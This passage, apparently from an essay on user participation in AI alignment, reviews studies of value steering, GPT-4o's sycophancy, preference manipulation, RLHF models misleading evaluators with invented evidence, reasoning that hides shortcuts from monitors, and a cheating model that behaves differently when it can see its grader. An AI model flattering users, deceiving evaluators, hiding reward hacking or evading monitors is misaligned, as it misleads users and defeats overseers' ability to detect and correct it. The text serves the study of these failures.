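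The reporting system that Dai, Raji and colleagues proposed would combine users' reports. If it also recorded the model version involved and what the developer did about the problem, users could check whether a fix had worked. A developer can use the reports to improve the product while keeping them private, but users need to see them to argue that a rule should change.

### Whose values prevail in a long conversation

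Participants in the diary study also wanted sliders for adjusting a model's values. In October 2026, some of the same researchers published *Model vs. User*, which tested how long methods that could implement such a slider keep working. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues had three open-weight models hold ten-turn conversations with another language model that played the user.

The conversations involved two pairs of opposing values: self-direction against security, and universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value, either with an instruction or by changing its internal activity directly. They also tried a version of each method that adjusted during the conversation. They measured which value was stronger with a *probe*, a simple model trained to recognise values from a language model's internal activity.

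Without any steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security, and universalism over power. When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to move towards it. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value the model had initially favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, and it made little difference whether the steering or the user was pushing for it.

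Steering could also wear off when the user agreed with it. In one set of conversations, both the instruction and the simulated user favoured power. The smallest model moved towards power over the first three or four turns, but by the seventh it had returned to favouring universalism. Its answers remained fluent, so a user who had set a slider might not notice that it had stopped working. Changing the model's internal activity often had a more lasting effect, but steering in some directions made the model repeat itself. The smallest model's coherence score fell as low as 23 out of 100, compared with 93 without steering.

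The study had no human participants, and the researchers did not check the probe against human judgements of the conversations. The assistant models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may hold a setting better. But testing only the first answer would have missed much of what the study found, which is a good reason to test a slider over a whole conversation and in both directions.

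### When users reward flattery

Real users' feedback can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

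OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the ratings accurately record what users liked at the time.

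*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it after users responded well in trials comparing the two versions. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. Their vague complaint turned out to be right and the trial results misleading, which is a good argument for interviewing testers about such complaints before release.

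Users provided both the ratings that helped cause GPT‑4o's sycophancy and the complaints that exposed it. A rating records a reaction to one answer, while someone who complains may have noticed a pattern over several conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that a single default could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Letting users choose a personality may help with differences in taste, but a user making a rash decision might choose the personality that encourages it.

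### Systems that change what people want

A system can also get better ratings by changing the person who gives them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

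In an assistance game, the goal θ usually stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model, θ describes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a particular time, and the system's actions can influence it. The same action can then have a different reward depending on which version of the person judges it.

Suppose Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, but it changes his mind, and he rates each later one at +100. Showing him nothing scores 0. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 in total after two rounds and +100 after three. The system will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

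Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but it would not prevent clickbait, which gets a good rating immediately and makes people trust the system less later. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and each has a weakness:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
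| The person's at the start | Can prevent them from changing their mind |
| What the person would have thought at each moment without the system | Leaves out improvements the system could have helped with, and can still encourage bad influence |
| The person's at each moment, as long as the system does not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system little it can do |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
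| One version of the person that someone has chosen as the right one | Someone has to make that choice, and the system may still change the person |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

They compare the usual form of RLHF to the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get a higher reward by persuading annotators with flattery, an authoritative tone or omitted information. Recommendation systems that add up clicks resemble the first row.

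Interviews and workshops also change what people want, as when a chat system's suggestions changed some participants' definitions of respect. The risk is smaller when nobody is training the interviewer to produce satisfied participants. But participation does not determine which version of a person should decide. Alice could choose in advance whether her assistant should refuse the fast food, remind her of her plan or wait twenty minutes and ask again. That gives her a say in how it handles a change of mind, but it also favours what she wanted when she set the rule, so she would need a way to revise it when she isn't hungry.

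Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will give the right answer in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one.

### Errors that look like good answers

Corrections, complaints and ratings all depend on people noticing what a system has done. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make this harder. They asked 35 people to judge within three minutes whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and ten students to judge within ten minutes whether a program worked. The researchers knew the right answers and paid participants more for correct judgements.

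After RLHF, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the test. The work was barely more likely to be correct. On one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that, even when wrong, often passed the simple tests people tried.

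This is harder to detect than ordinary overoptimisation because people's own approval also rose. Asking more people to judge the answers in the same way would have made the model look better.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models had about 7 billion parameters and are several generations old. The evaluators were also short of time, and more time would probably have helped, since people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions. But users rarely have unlimited time either, and many ask a model for help because they can't do the task themselves.

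### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of cheating. Shi proposes that interfaces show this reasoning to the people giving feedback. This could help them catch errors that aren't visible in the answer, but only if training doesn't teach the model to keep evidence of those errors out of its reasoning.

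Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, describes how this can happen in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

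If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model mention them less often. A reviewer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

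In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This helps keep the reasoning informative, but it also means that developers cannot simply train away every problem that a monitor or a user finds. They may have to fix the task that rewarded the shortcut.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

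Even if a developer interviews the right people, understands them correctly and writes rules they all endorse, a model trained on those rules may explain them perfectly and still break them. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains this in terms of incentives. An agent earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule yields more reward on average, net of penalties, than following it, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle.

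Suppose an agent gains 10 extra points by breaking a rule and loses 50 if it is caught. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the average penalty is 15 points and the agent does better by obeying. If the agent learns to avoid the monitor and the catch rate drops to 10%, the average penalty falls to 5 points and the agent does better by breaking the rule. Better interviews would not change this calculation, although they might lead to a better rule.

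Baum also argues that an agent can learn to follow safety rules in training designed to teach them and ignore them elsewhere. An Anthropic experiment shows how small the difference between the two settings can be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat. In ordinary conversation, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it would do such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see the grader. Workshop participants who talked to this model would probably have approved of it.

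*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good evidence that the models behave better on the tasks tested, but it doesn't help users spot the cheating that remains.

Participants can still notice harm that a developer's tests do not cover. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, but users noticed it within days. They can also tell developers which shortcuts matter. For example, someone who is afraid of the dark can explain why skipping a check of the street lighting matters at midnight, even though it is harmless at noon.

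Suppose the travel assistant says it has checked the lighting on every route but has never looked it up. If 90% of the roads it recommends are lit anyway, nine out of ten travellers have no reason to complain. The tenth can report that her road was dark, but she can't tell whether the assistant skipped the check or used an old map. Her report gives the developer a reason to look at the log of the data the assistant requested, which would show that it skipped the check for all ten travellers.
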